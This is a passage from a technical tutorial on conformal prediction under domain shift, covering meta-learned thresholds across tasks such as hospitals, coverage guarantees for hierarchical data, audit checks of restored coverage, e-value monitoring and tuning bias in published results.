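| Prediction-powered correction | unlabelled target inputs, a model of the scores | none | no fixed floor |

SPI and GESPI are the easiest to apply, since they need only a list of source scores, which a hospital may be able to share when it can't share patient records. StCP needs the source inputs and a trained network, but it can adjust for a change in the mix of patients. SemiCP needs no source data. A team can give it a floor by applying the same limits, for example by never using a threshold below the 44th target score.

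The floor in the table is an average over calibration samples. For a single sample of 50, the 44th score covers at least about 78% of cases with 95% confidence, compared with 82.6% for the 46th. A team that needs a stronger guarantee can raise the lower limit to the 49th score, which the binomial rule selects. The source scores can then only enlarge the sets, and they have little room to change the threshold because only one target score lies above the limit.

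## Learning the threshold from related tasks

The methods so far use data from a single source domain, so they can't estimate how much the right threshold tends to change from one domain to the next. An organisation with labelled data from many domains can. Suppose the company behind the invented classifier has installed it in 40 hospitals, each of which labelled 1,000 of its own cases, and a 41st hospital has only 15 labels. Each hospital is a task, meaning a prediction problem with its own data distribution. The company can use the spread of the 40 earlier thresholds to judge how far to trust the 15 new scores.

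Borrowing of this kind assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, as if someone had drawn all 41 hospitals at random from one large family. The hospitals may differ greatly in patients and equipment, as long as the new one is no more likely to be unusual than the others. The rank argument then applies to hospitals as it did to cases, so the number of hospitals limits how strong the guarantee can be. If scores within a hospital have a correlation of 0.05, then by the survey formula from the section on setting a threshold, the 40,000 labels are equivalent to about 785 independent ones. Labelling more cases in the same 40 hospitals cannot raise that figure above 800.

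### An average over tasks can hide a badly covered task

If we assume only that tasks are exchangeable, the coverage guarantee is an average over tasks as well as cases. Suppose one threshold covers 94% of cases at nine out of ten hospitals and 54% at the tenth, which has an old scanner. Average coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds. But for as long as the tenth hospital uses this threshold, almost half of its patients get a prediction set without the right diagnosis.

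When a hospital recalibrates using only its own labels, any shortfall in coverage comes from an unlucky sample, and fresh labels can correct it. A threshold learned from other hospitals leaves the hospital with the old scanner with a lasting shortfall, which only that hospital's own labels can reveal.

### Predicting for a new group without any labels

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, study data that come in groups, such as several measurements on each of several people. For a new person with no measurements yet, their simplest valid method draws one random observation from each earlier person. These observations and the new person's first one are exchangeable, so the ordinary rule applies with the number of people in place of the number of labels. With 40 hospitals as the groups, the threshold is the 37th smallest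 of 40 scores, and average coverage is 37/41, or 90.2%.

This method uses only 40 of the 40,000 labels, and a second random draw gives a different threshold. In one simulated dataset with 100 groups of 100 observations, the lower end of a 90% interval ranged from −3.7 to −1.2 over 1,000 draws. Repeated subsampling gives much steadier results by making many such draws and averaging the p-values of each candidate answer. As with jackknife+, the guaranteed coverage is only 1 − 2α, though coverage in practice is close to 1 − α or above it.

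Another method, CDF pooling, uses every label. For each possible threshold, it computes the share of scores at or below it in each group and averages the shares across groups. It then takes the smallest threshold at which the average reaches 90%. A hospital with 100 labels therefore has as much influence as one with 10,000. CDF pooling gave the smallest sets in most comparisons, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many groups, and in one simulation it covered too little with 35 groups or fewer. A "double conformal" method, which first builds a set within each group and then a set across the groups, is valid but gives larger sets than necessary. In the same simulation, its intervals were 7.8 to 8.6 wide with 200 or more groups, though a width of about 4.65 is enough for 90% coverage.

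Dunn and colleagues also tested the methods on the reaction times of 18 commercial drivers over nine days of short sleep. They predicted each driver's times from those of the other 17.

| Method | Coverage at a 90% target | Coverage at an 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| CDF pooling | 87% | 78% |
| One observation per driver | 94% | 83% |
| Repeated subsampling | 95% | 84% |

With 17 drivers, rounding alone raises expected coverage to 17/18, or 94.4%, when calibration uses one observation per driver. CDF pooling does not round this way, but it makes no allowance for the unseen driver. Fitting the model also used half of the drivers, which left only nine for setting the threshold.

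A coverage guarantee that holds on average over groups can be strengthened without labels from the new group if each earlier group contains independent repeated measurements of the same input, such as several readings for one patient. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, define a hierarchical form of exchangeability and extend conformal prediction and jackknife+ to it. For repeated measurements, they construct sets with "second-moment coverage", which means that the average of the squared miss rate is at most α². A patient's squared miss rate is the chance that the set misses both of two independent readings.

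If the miss rate is 6% for nine patients in ten and 46% for the tenth, the average is 10%, which an ordinary guarantee permits at a 90% target. Second-moment coverage rules this case out because the average squared miss rate is 2.4%, well above its 1% limit. At the same target, it allows at most one patient in nine to have a miss rate of 30% or more, while the ordinary guarantee allows one in three. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, second-moment coverage made sets wider when the fitted model was poorly calibrated and only slightly wider when it was accurate. Limiting double misses to 1% by ranking groups also requires at least 99 groups, for the same reason that 99% coverage requires 99 labels.

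### Learning to read a few scores

If a new hospital has 15 labels, the methods for unseen groups don't use them. Fisch and colleagues train a model on earlier tasks to predict a threshold from a few scores. Their method needs two sets of earlier tasks, one for training the model and one for calibration.

1. The training tasks teach a score that adapts quickly. For classification this is a prototypical network, which converts each input to a vector and represents each class by the average vector of its few labelled examples. A candidate class gets a high score if its average lies far from the new input compared with the other classes. For numerical answers, a simple regression on learned features takes the place of the class averages, and the score is the size of the error.
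2. In a new task with n labels, the method scores each labelled example after adapting the model to the other n − 1. These leave-one-out scores resemble the scores of new cases, because no example helps to predict itself.
3. A second network, the quantile predictor, takes the n leave-one-out scores and predicts the score below which 90% of new cases in that task will lie. It learns this on the training tasks, where plentiful labels give the correct answer. Its design makes the order of the n scores irrelevant.
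4. The calibration tasks measure the quantile predictor's errors, and the method adds a correction to every predicted threshold.

The quantile predictor has to learn from scores on tasks that the score model has not seen, because scores on tasks it was trained on would look too good. Fisch and colleagues divide the training tasks into folds, score each fold with a model trained on the others, and train the quantile predictor on all the results. They then train the final score model on every fold. Its scores may differ from those used to train the quantile predictor, but the guarantee still holds because step 4 measures the whole procedure.

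For the correction, the method treats each of the T calibration tasks as if it were new. It takes n labels from task i, predicts a threshold Qᵢ, and uses the task's other labels to estimate Fᵢ(t), the share of its cases with scores of at most t. The correction λ is the smallest number for which

(F₁(Q₁ + λ) + … + F_T(Q_T + λ)) / (T + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The threshold for the new task is its own predicted threshold plus λ, which is positive if the predictor tends to guess too low and can be negative if it tends to guess too high. λ is chosen by CDF pooling with one more task in the denominator, as if the new task contributed a share of zero. This change gives an average guarantee for any number of calibration tasks, T. λ is finite only when T is at least (1 − α)/α, which means at least nine tasks for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. For 90% coverage with nine tasks, λ must be large enough to cover every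 observed case in all nine. With 40 tasks, it must cover an average of 92.25% of their cases.

The guarantee holds even if the quantile predictor is poor. A predictor that ignored the new scores would give every hospital the same correction, and average coverage would still reach the target.

### Experiments with 16 examples

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. In *mini*ImageNet, each task is to sort photographs into ten classes that were not in the model's training data. In FewRel, each task is to sort Wikipedia sentences by ten new relations between two named things, such as a person and an employer. Both datasets supply 16 labelled examples per class, or 160 per task. The third kind of task uses 296 ChEMBL assays, each measuring how strongly compounds act on one biological target, with 16 labelled compounds per task.

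The comparison method is full conformal prediction with the same meta-learned score, so the differences come from how each method sets the threshold. The table gives coverage, followed by the average number of classes, or the interval width for ChEMBL. The last column shows the version that adds a confidence level δ of 0.1.

| Data | Target | Full conformal | Learned threshold | Learned, with δ |
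|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95% | 100%, 10.00 | 95%, 3.80 | 96%, 3.98 |
| Photographs | 90% | 94%, 4.22 | 90%, 2.85 | 91%, 2.96 |
| Photographs | 80% | 83%, 2.38 | 80%, 1.89 | 81%, 1.95 |
| Sentences | 95% | 100%, 10.00 | 95%, 1.65 | 96%, 1.71 |
| Sentences | 90% | 94%, 1.84 | 90%, 1.39 | 91%, 1.42 |
| Sentences | 80% | 83%, 1.25 | 80%, 1.12 | 81%, 1.14 |
| Compounds | 95% | 100%, infinite | 97%, 3.44 | 99%, 5.25 |
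| Compounds | 90% | 94%, 3.28 | 92%, 2.62 | 95%, 3.02 |
| Compounds | 80% | 82%, 2.08 | 82%, 1.95 | 86%, 2.16 |

The 95% rows look dramatic because a finite threshold at that target requires at least 19 labels, and only 16 were available. On photographs and sentences, full conformal prediction returned all ten classes only because the experiment required a separate threshold for each class. One shared threshold would have had 160 labels, more than enough for 95%.

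At lower targets, part of the learned threshold's advantage still comes from rounding. At a 90% target, the ordinary rule rounds up to 16/17, or 94%, while the learned threshold can be set for 90%. The cleanest comparison is on compounds at an 80% target, where both methods covered 82% and the learned threshold made the intervals 6% narrower. The gains on photographs were larger, but coverage also differed. The width of 3.44 at 95% is on a logarithmic scale of potency, so the interval spans a roughly 2,700-fold range of concentrations.

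Coverage on compounds exceeded the target by about two points at every level, probably because only 44 assays were available for testing. If each trial used 43 of them for calibration, the formula required average coverage of 97.2% on those 43 for a 95% target and 92.1% for a 90% target.

One common heuristic, used without any correction, adds classes in order of probability until their total probability reaches the target. With a 95% target, it returned 4.38 classes on average for photographs, with 97% coverage, and 2.98 for sentences, with 99% coverage. It was too cautious on these data, and it would offer no protection where the model's probabilities are too confident.

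The version with δ corrects for having only a finite sample from each calibration task by lowering the permitted error. The reduction is inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of calibration labels, up to logarithmic factors. With δ = 0.1 and 40 hospitals, the permitted error falls from 10% to 7.7% if each hospital has 1,000 labels, and to 2.8% if each has 100. However, δ accounts only for the choice of cases within the calibration hospitals, not for an unlucky choice of hospitals, and coverage is still an average over tasks.

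### Coverage of single tasks as labels accumulate

Fisch and colleagues prove that if the quantile predictor's error vanishes as the number of examples, n, grows, coverage reaches the target in every task. The error of their predicted 80% quantile did fall on photographs as they added examples. But the proof does not guarantee this coverage for any particular n.

Suppose errors are normally distributed and their typical size varies by about 30% between tasks. With sixteen errors from a new task, its typical error size can be estimated to within about 18%, so an ideal predictor gives those errors roughly three quarters of the weight and the earlier tasks one quarter. If typical error size varied by only 10% between tasks, the new errors would get a quarter of the weight. The table shows the range in which coverage would lie for about two tasks in three, given a 90% target and 30% variation.

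| Labels in the new task | Coverage for about two tasks in three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% to 97% |
| 16 | 84% to 94% |
| 50 | 86% to 93% |
| 200 | 88% to 92% |

Using 16 labels cuts the spread in coverage between tasks by more than half, but coverage on many tasks is still several points below the target. The remaining spread is about as wide as that of an ordinary conformal threshold set from 16 labels, whose coverage has a standard deviation of 5.5 points around a mean of 94%. The calculation also assumes that the predictor knows the shape of the error distribution. Coverage could be much lower at a hospital whose errors have an unfamiliar shape, with a few very large ones.

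### Borrowing only for the score

If earlier tasks influence the score but not the threshold, the new task keeps its own coverage guarantee. Dunn and colleagues use this idea for a person who already has some measurements. They score a measurement by its distance from an estimate of the person's mean, which they shrink towards the average of the other people. They rank only this person's measurements, so the ordinary coverage guarantee holds and needs the usual minimum number of labels. With 20 measurements per person, shrinking the mean made the intervals smaller when measurements varied much more within people than between them, but made little difference when the two variances were equal.

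*Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction* (Park, Cohen and Simeone, 2022) applies the same principle to neural networks in a method called meta-XB. It learns a network's starting weights from earlier tasks, then adapts the network to a new task with a few steps of training. Like jackknife+, meta-XB repeats this adaptation once for each labelled example, leaving that example out and then scoring it. With nine labelled examples, the nine adapted networks each score every candidate answer for a new input, and meta-XB keeps the candidate's lowest score. At a 90% target, the candidate enters the set if that score is no higher than the highest score among the nine left-out examples. In general, at least ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ of the left-out examples must have scores at least as high as the candidate's, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

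Taking the lowest score makes it easier for a candidate to enter the prediction set. This raises the coverage guarantee from the 1 − 2α of jackknife+ to 1 − α, but makes the sets larger. Leaving out groups instead of single examples requires fewer fits but uses part of the permitted error. With 50 labels in five groups, the method cannot guarantee coverage above about 83%.

The starting weights are fixed before the new task's labels arrive, and the calculation treats those labels symmetrically. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for each task separately, averaged over the labels that the task might have supplied. This holds even if the tasks are not exchangeable or the method learns from only two earlier tasks. Unsuitable earlier tasks make the prediction sets larger but do not reduce average coverage.

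To keep the sets small, meta-XB chooses the starting weights that minimise average set size on earlier tasks. Set size changes in whole steps, so ordinary gradient training doesn't work. Park, Cohen and Simeone therefore replace each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth curve during training. The final sets still use exact comparisons, so this approximation doesn't affect coverage.

In a simulation with five classes, nine labels per task and a 90% target, meta-XB trained on 100 earlier tasks returned sets of about three classes on average. Cross-validation without earlier tasks returned more than four. Meta-learning gave smaller sets up to about 40 labels per task, and from 80 labels the conventional methods were better. Part of the difference may come from the models, since the conventional methods used a support vector classifier and the meta-learned ones a neural network.

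They also classified radio signals by how the transmitter encodes them, with two candidate types, nine labels per task and a 90% target. Both conventional methods returned uninformative sets that usually contained both types. The one that splits the nine labels cannot avoid this, because fewer than nine remain for calibration. Meta-XB returned smaller sets and kept coverage in each task. Its sets were also smaller on pairs of *mini*ImageNet classes, with four labels and an 80% target. Nine labels at 90% and four at 80% are the fewest that the guarantee allows.

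Park, Cohen and Simeone also ran the method of Fisch and colleagues, and its coverage fell below the target in individual tasks on both the radio signals and the photographs. This is consistent with the original guarantee, which applies only to average coverage across tasks, but a hospital choosing between this method and meta-XB would care about the shortfalls. But the guarantee of meta-XB is also only marginal.

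### A guarantee for most tasks

*PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) guarantees coverage in most new tasks, rather than on average over tasks. The user chooses three numbers: the permitted error α within a task, the share γ of new tasks that may exceed it, and the probability δ that unrepresentative calibration tasks make the guarantee fail. With α = γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the method has a 95% chance of finding a threshold that gives at least 90% coverage in at least 90% of new tasks. The share of new tasks is taken over random draws of both the task and the few labels used to adapt the score to it.

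The algorithm applies the binomial rule twice. In each calibration task, it adapts the score to a few labels and computes a cautious threshold from the rest, with a failure probability of γ/2. It then applies the rule to the T thresholds to find a value at least as high as the thresholds of a share 1 − γ/2 or more of new tasks. Coverage in a new task falls short only if the task's own cautious threshold would have been too low or would have exceeded the chosen value. Each event has a probability of at most γ/2, so the probability that either happens is at most γ.

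The first step requires at least 29 calibration labels in each task. The second requires enough tasks, T, that (1 − γ/2)ᵀ ≤ δ, which means at least 59 for the settings above. Park, Lee and colleagues set δ to 0.00001, which raises the minimum to 225 tasks. They used 500 calibration tasks in most experiments and 250 in one. With 500 tasks, the rule takes the 494th smallest task threshold, and with 250 it takes the largest.

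The method uses a new task's labels only to adapt the score, and the threshold stays the same for every task. On *mini*ImageNet and FewRel, with five classes and 25 labels per new task, it kept the error below 10% in at least 90% of tasks. Neither pooling all the calibration tasks into one sample nor using the method of Fisch and colleagues achieved this.

Park, Lee and colleagues also calibrated on 100 labels from the new task and found the result too conservative, but this comparison is less fair than it looks. At δ = 0.00001, the binomial rule needs 110 labels for a finite threshold, so with 100 it had to return all five classes every time. At δ = 0.05, the same 100 labels would give an average coverage of 95%. An experiment with digitally corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and an 80% target makes a better comparison, because its 200 extra target labels were enough for a finite threshold.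 Calibrating on those labels was only slightly worse than transferring the threshold, so the main benefit of transfer was that it needed fewer labels.

Another experiment used American telephone surveys to predict whether a person had ever had a heart attack. Each task was one state in one year, with calibration tasks from 2015 to 2019 and test tasks from 2020. The transferred threshold again met the 10% error limit. However, only about 6% of respondents had had a heart attack, so a set containing only "no" for everyone would already cover about 94% of cases. Meeting the limit therefore shows little about coverage of people who have had a heart attack, which would need a separate guarantee for that class.

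### How many earlier tasks each guarantee needs

The table gives the minimum numbers for a 90% target. Learned scores and quantile predictors need further tasks for training.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Earlier tasks | Labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case per task | average over tasks | 9 | none |
| CDF pooling | average over tasks, in the limit of many | no exact guarantee | none |
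| Double conformal | average over tasks | 39, with 39 labels each | none |
| Second-moment coverage | squared miss rate, for repeated measurements | 99 | none |
| Learned threshold (Fisch and colleagues) | average over tasks | 9 | any number, 16 or more per task in tests |
| PAC sets for meta-learning | 90% of tasks, with 95% confidence | 59, with 29 labels each | enough to adapt the score |
| Meta-XB | each task, averaged over its possible labels | none | 9 |

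Dunn and colleagues also keep candidates whose p-value equals α exactly, so their version of the first method needs ten groups.

A hospital with 15 labels could use a method from the rows that need no labels from it, but the guarantee would not be specific to that hospital. Meta-XB needs the fewest assumptions and fits the hospital's situation best. PAC sets are useful to the company, which may have to promise in advance that most of its future customers will be well covered.

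### When a new domain is one more draw from the family

All of these methods except meta-XB assume that the new task is exchangeable with the earlier ones. For systems that gain new classes over time, Park, Lee and colleagues defend the stronger assumption that tasks are drawn independently, if the classes arrive without any systematic pattern. They accept that this assumption will rarely hold exactly, and leave relaxing it to future work.

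Large teaching hospitals may buy a diagnostic system first and small rural clinics later, so the 41st customer may differ from the first 40 in a predictable direction. No correction computed on teaching hospitals accounts for this. The company could calibrate only on earlier customers that resemble the new one, but it may then have fewer than the nine needed for a 90% guarantee. The five CAMELYON17 hospitals are already too few, since even a threshold above every score observed in them would give a guarantee of only 5/6, or 83%.

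Calibration tasks can also overlap, which leaves fewer independent tasks than the total. In the *mini*ImageNet experiment, Park, Lee and colleagues drew 500 calibration tasks of five classes from only 16 classes, so each class appeared in about 156 tasks. Their threshold worked on test tasks from 20 other classes, which is encouraging. But the minimum of 225 tasks assumes independent draws, and 16 classes fall far short of supplying that many. In the heart survey, the 265 calibration tasks were 53 areas observed in five years, and the test year used the same areas. That experiment resembles yearly recalibration of known sites more than expansion to a new one.

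A company can test exchangeability with a few labels. For example, it can take 15 random scores from each of 59 earlier hospitals and from the new one, then compute each hospital's median. If all 60 hospitals are exchangeable and no medians are tied, the new hospital has the highest median with probability 1/60. Ranking highest is strong evidence that the new hospital doesn't belong to the family, but a middling rank is only weak evidence that it does, because the test can detect only large differences with 15 scores per hospital. The company can also set a threshold for each past hospital using only the hospitals that came before it, and check the coverage. If coverage falls steadily with each new hospital, their order matters, so they aren't exchangeable.

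The limits placed on a threshold borrowed from one source also work here, provided the score doesn't depend on the new hospital's 15 labels. Keeping a learned threshold between the 13th smallest and the largest new score again ensures average coverage of at least 81% at that hospital, whatever the other 40 hospitals are like. The method of Fisch and colleagues would need a change, because its score adapts to the new labels. The company could use some of the labels to adapt the score and the rest to set the limits, though 15 labels are few to split.

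## Checking whether coverage has been restored

A team that has recalibrated on 50 labels might count how often the new prediction sets contain the right answer on those same 50 cases. The result is always 92%, however bad the model or the sample, because the threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores and so exactly 46 of the sets contain the right answer. Leaving out each case in turn doesn't help, because the result is then always 90%. The threshold becomes the 45th smallest of the other 49 scores, and the left-out case scores no higher than that exactly when it ranks among the lowest 45 of all 50.

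Checking coverage requires labelled cases that were not used to set the threshold, which Zwart calls an audit split. Once the threshold is fixed, each audit case is an independent trial with the same chance of being covered, so the number covered follows a binomial distribution.

Target-only recalibration on a fair sample doesn't strictly need this check, because the rank argument already guarantees average coverage. The check matters when the team doubts that the sample was fair, or when the method relies on an assumption about the shift, as methods that use estimated weights or pseudo-labels do. The check cases should then come from the cases the predictor receives in use, preferably after the recalibration. If they come from the same convenience sample as the calibration labels, they lack the same hard cases, and the check will probably pass even if coverage is still too low.

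### Two sources of chance in one measured rate

Coverage measured on m check cases varies because the calibration sample might have been lucky or unlucky, and because the check sample might have been too. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution that combines the two. If the threshold is the r-th smallest of n calibration scores and there are no ties, the probability that c of the m check cases are covered is

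P(c) = C(c + r − 1, c) × C(m − c + n − r, m − c) / C(n + m, m)

The denominator counts the ways the calibration and check scores can interleave, which are all equally likely under exchangeability. The numerator counts those that put exactly c check scores below the threshold. The distribution of c is called beta-binomial because c is a binomial count whose success rate follows the beta distribution described earlier.

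With n = 50, r = 46 and m = 100, a sound recalibration covers 90.2 check cases on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1. The calibration sample alone would give a standard deviation of 4.1, and the check sample alone 2.9. In 96% of sound recalibrations, the predictor covers between 79 and 98 of the 100 check cases. The probability of 80 or fewer is 4.5%, so a count that low is reasonable grounds to suspect the sampling, the assumptions or the code.

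A binomial test against 90% coverage would reject at 84 or fewer covered examples. That happens in 13% of correct recalibrations on 50 labels, because many of them produce a threshold that covers less than 90%. The binomial test suits a team that wants to know whether its own threshold reaches 90%, while the beta-binomial test checks whether the recalibration behaved as the theory predicts.

Suppose 85 of the 100 check cases are covered. A sound recalibration gives a result this low or lower 17% of the time, so the team has no evidence of a fault. The exact 95% binomial interval for the threshold's coverage runs from 76.5% to 91.4%. If the team trusts its sampling, it can also use a formula from Marques's proof, which gives the probability that the next case is covered as (r + c)/(n + m + 1). Here that is 131/151, or 86.8%, slightly closer to the target than the observed 85%.

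### What a check costs in labels

The table gives the approximate number of check cases needed to tell a threshold with too little coverage from one that covers 90%. The numbers are for a one-sided binomial test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. They are based on the normal approximation, and an exact test needs somewhat more cases, especially in the first two rows.

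| True coverage | Check cases needed |
|---|---|
| 78% | 50 |
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,500 |

Telling 85% coverage from 90% therefore takes 250 labels, five times as many as the recalibration used. If the team added those labels to the original 50 calibration labels instead, the standard deviation of coverage would fall from 4.1 points to 1.7, and the chance of coverage below 85% would drop from 11% to less than 1%, so a team that trusts its sampling is better off using every label for calibration.

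Adding calibration labels from a biased source doesn't remove the bias, and adding labels from the source domain doesn't correct errors caused by a wrong assumption about the shift. These errors can lower coverage by ten points or more, which a check on a modest number of cases can often detect. If the new threshold covers only 78% of cases, no better than the old one, a check on 100 cases will find 80 or fewer covered about seven times in ten. If it covers 70%, the check will almost always find 80 or fewer covered.

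The team can also reuse the check labels. If the check passes, the team can merge the 100 check cases with the original 50 and compute a threshold from all 150. Merging only after a pass makes the threshold slightly too low, but the effect is small. Over all sound samples, the merged threshold misses at most 10% of cases on average, and 95.5% of those samples pass, so the average miss rate among those that pass is at most 0.10/0.955, or 10.5%. If the check fails because the first sample was biased, the team can discard that sample and recalibrate on the fairly drawn check cases.

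### Monitoring coverage as labels arrive

Labels often arrive one at a time, for example as biopsy results come back. A team that repeats the binomial test after every label, stopping at the first alarm, will raise false alarms far more often than 5% of the time. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) recommends e-values, which remain valid however often the team checks.

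The team can monitor coverage with a running product that starts at 1. Suppose the target is 90% and the team wants to detect a fall to 78%. Each covered case multiplies the product by 0.78/0.90, or about 0.87, and each miss multiplies it by 0.22/0.10, or 2.2. The team raises the alarm when the product reaches 20. If the threshold covers at least 90% of cases throughout, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/20.

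If true coverage is 78%, the alarm comes after about 50 labelled cases on average. If it is 85%, the product of the same multipliers tends to shrink slowly, so the alarm may never come. Tuning the multipliers to 85% makes that shortfall detectable, but detection takes about 250 cases on average.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) treats the product as a gambler's wealth. Each case multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(z − α), where z is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. The multipliers above correspond to λ = 4/3. The bet can change from case to case as long as it depends only on earlier cases, so the team can adjust it to the apparent shortfall. The false-alarm guarantee requires no assumption about how the distribution of cases changes.

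A monitor set to exactly 90% is too strict after an ordinary recalibration on 50 labels, because 43% of the resulting thresholds cover less than that. Valentin warns that any test with plenty of data eventually rejects a predictor for a negligible shortfall, and suggests a tolerance of one to five percentage points. Another sensible level for the monitor is 82.6%, because a threshold at the 46th smallest score covers at least that much with 95% confidence.

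Valentin tested this kind of monitor on simulated robot tracking, in which the software ignored a steady drift in the robot's movement. Of the 20 runs of 500 steps at each drift level, the monitor raised an alarm in none at half the baseline drift, three at the baseline and nine at double the baseline, where the median alarm came after 143 steps. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that coverage is intact, particularly after few labels.

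### Choosing among methods on one sample

Timans and colleagues compute a separate product for each candidate threshold. They warn that the guarantee holds over time for each threshold, but not when choosing among them. The same problem arises when a team tries several recalibration methods on one small sample and keeps the best.

Suppose ten methods each cover 85% of cases, and the team measures all of them on the same 100 check cases. If their errors were independent, the highest of the ten measured rates would average about 90%. The team would report that this method restores coverage, though it still covers only 85% of cases. Methods built on the same model make many of the same errors, so the highest measured rate overstates coverage by less than this in practice.

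Choosing settings on the calibration sample is worse, because it lowers coverage as well as making the reported coverage less accurate. This happened in the earlier example of choosing between scores by set size. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the resulting coverage gap "tuning bias" and bounds it by adding a term for the range of settings tried.

*SpeedCP* (2025) reports a milder result. It tuned two settings on the full calibration set and reused that set for calibration, then compared this with tuning on one half and calibrating on the other. Coverage and set size were similar, and the paper describes the distortion from reuse as slight. But it justifies reuse by arguing that the chosen settings approach fixed values when the calibration set is large. With 50 labels, the settings can vary a lot from sample to sample, so the result is weak evidence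 that reuse is safe here.

Choosing the method on one part of the labels and calibrating on the rest avoids the problem but leaves a smaller calibration sample. A team that has too few labels to split can instead correct for the number of methods tried. As with a joint guarantee for several classes, each of the M methods gets a failure probability of δ/M (the Bonferroni correction), and the team can then pick any of them. With 50 labels, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, a single method uses the 49th smallest score as its threshold, while two methods must both use the largest. With ten methods, even the largest score is not enough, because its failure probability is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00515 and the limit is 0.005, so the thresholds become infinite. With 51 labels, they would be finite.

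Angelopoulos and Bates describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing δ among candidates. A team lists its candidates in an order chosen before seeing the labels, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. This suits a team with several complete predictors that need no target labels, such as source thresholds with different weights. On 50 target labels with δ = 0.05, a candidate passes if its sets miss at most one right answer, and the team may use any candidate that passed. A good candidate placed after a bad one never gets tested.

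These corrections account only for the methods the team includes in them. If a team tries six variants, drops four as unpromising and corrects for only two, it has not corrected for choosing those two from the six.

### Reading published claims of restored coverage

Many papers pool their labelled target cases, split the pool at random into calibration and test parts, and repeat. If no scores are tied, the random split alone makes the ranks exchangeable. Target-only recalibration with 50 calibration cases then has an average coverage of 46/51, or 90.2%, over the splits, whatever the pool contains. The experiment tests the code, but it can't show whether the pool resembles the cases that a hospital will see next. Testing on cases from later dates or other patients gives evidence of that. In the ChEMBL experiment, coverage stayed below its 80% target when the newest compounds were the test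 set.

The more splits an average covers, the closer it should be to the theoretical value. Angelopoulos and Bates give the standard deviation of average coverage over R independent splits, which is 5.1/√R percentage points for 50 calibration and 100 test cases. An average of 88% is unremarkable over ten splits, where the standard deviation is 1.6 points. Over 100 splits, the standard deviation is 0.5 points, so the same average indicates a mistake, perhaps a missing "+ 1" in the quantile.

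Boman argues that papers needn't report coverage as a measure of quality, because any deviation from the target level comes from chance or a faulty implementation. This is true when calibration and test data are exchangeable. Under a change of domain, it is true only for methods that calibrate on labels drawn fairly from the new domain. For all other methods, measured coverage is the main result.

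An average that matches the target also doesn't show how much coverage varies between samples. Zwart simulated 100 calibration scores followed by a window of 100 cases. Coverage in the window fell below 90% in 41% of runs with the ordinary rule and in 9.6% with his small-sample correction, close to the 10% he had allowed. A useful paper reports the spread of coverage or the share of runs below the target, along with the number of labels per run.

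Coverage also means little without set size. A method that returns every possible answer for half of its cases and covers 80% of the others reaches a 90% target overall, but its informative sets miss the correct answer 20% of the time instead of 10%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest grouping cases by the size of their prediction sets and reporting the lowest coverage in any group, which would reveal the 80% coverage in this example. With 100 check cases, some groups will be too small for this figure to be reliable.

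Average set sizes from different papers are rarely comparable, because they depend on the underlying model. Boman proposes averaging set size over the error rates that matter for a given model, from zero up to the share of cases where its top answer is wrong, which is 7% for a model with 93% accuracy. Within one paper, a smaller set is an improvement only if coverage is the same, and some published gains arise only because a rival method rounds its coverage up.

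A coverage check can also measure the error rate among single-label sets without more labels, as Zwart's audit of one Tox21 endpoint shows. On independent compounds, 77% of the prediction sets contained one label and 23% contained both. About 8% of all compounds received a single, wrong label, so overall coverage was about 92%. A chemist who acted only on single-label sets, however, would be wrong about one time in ten.
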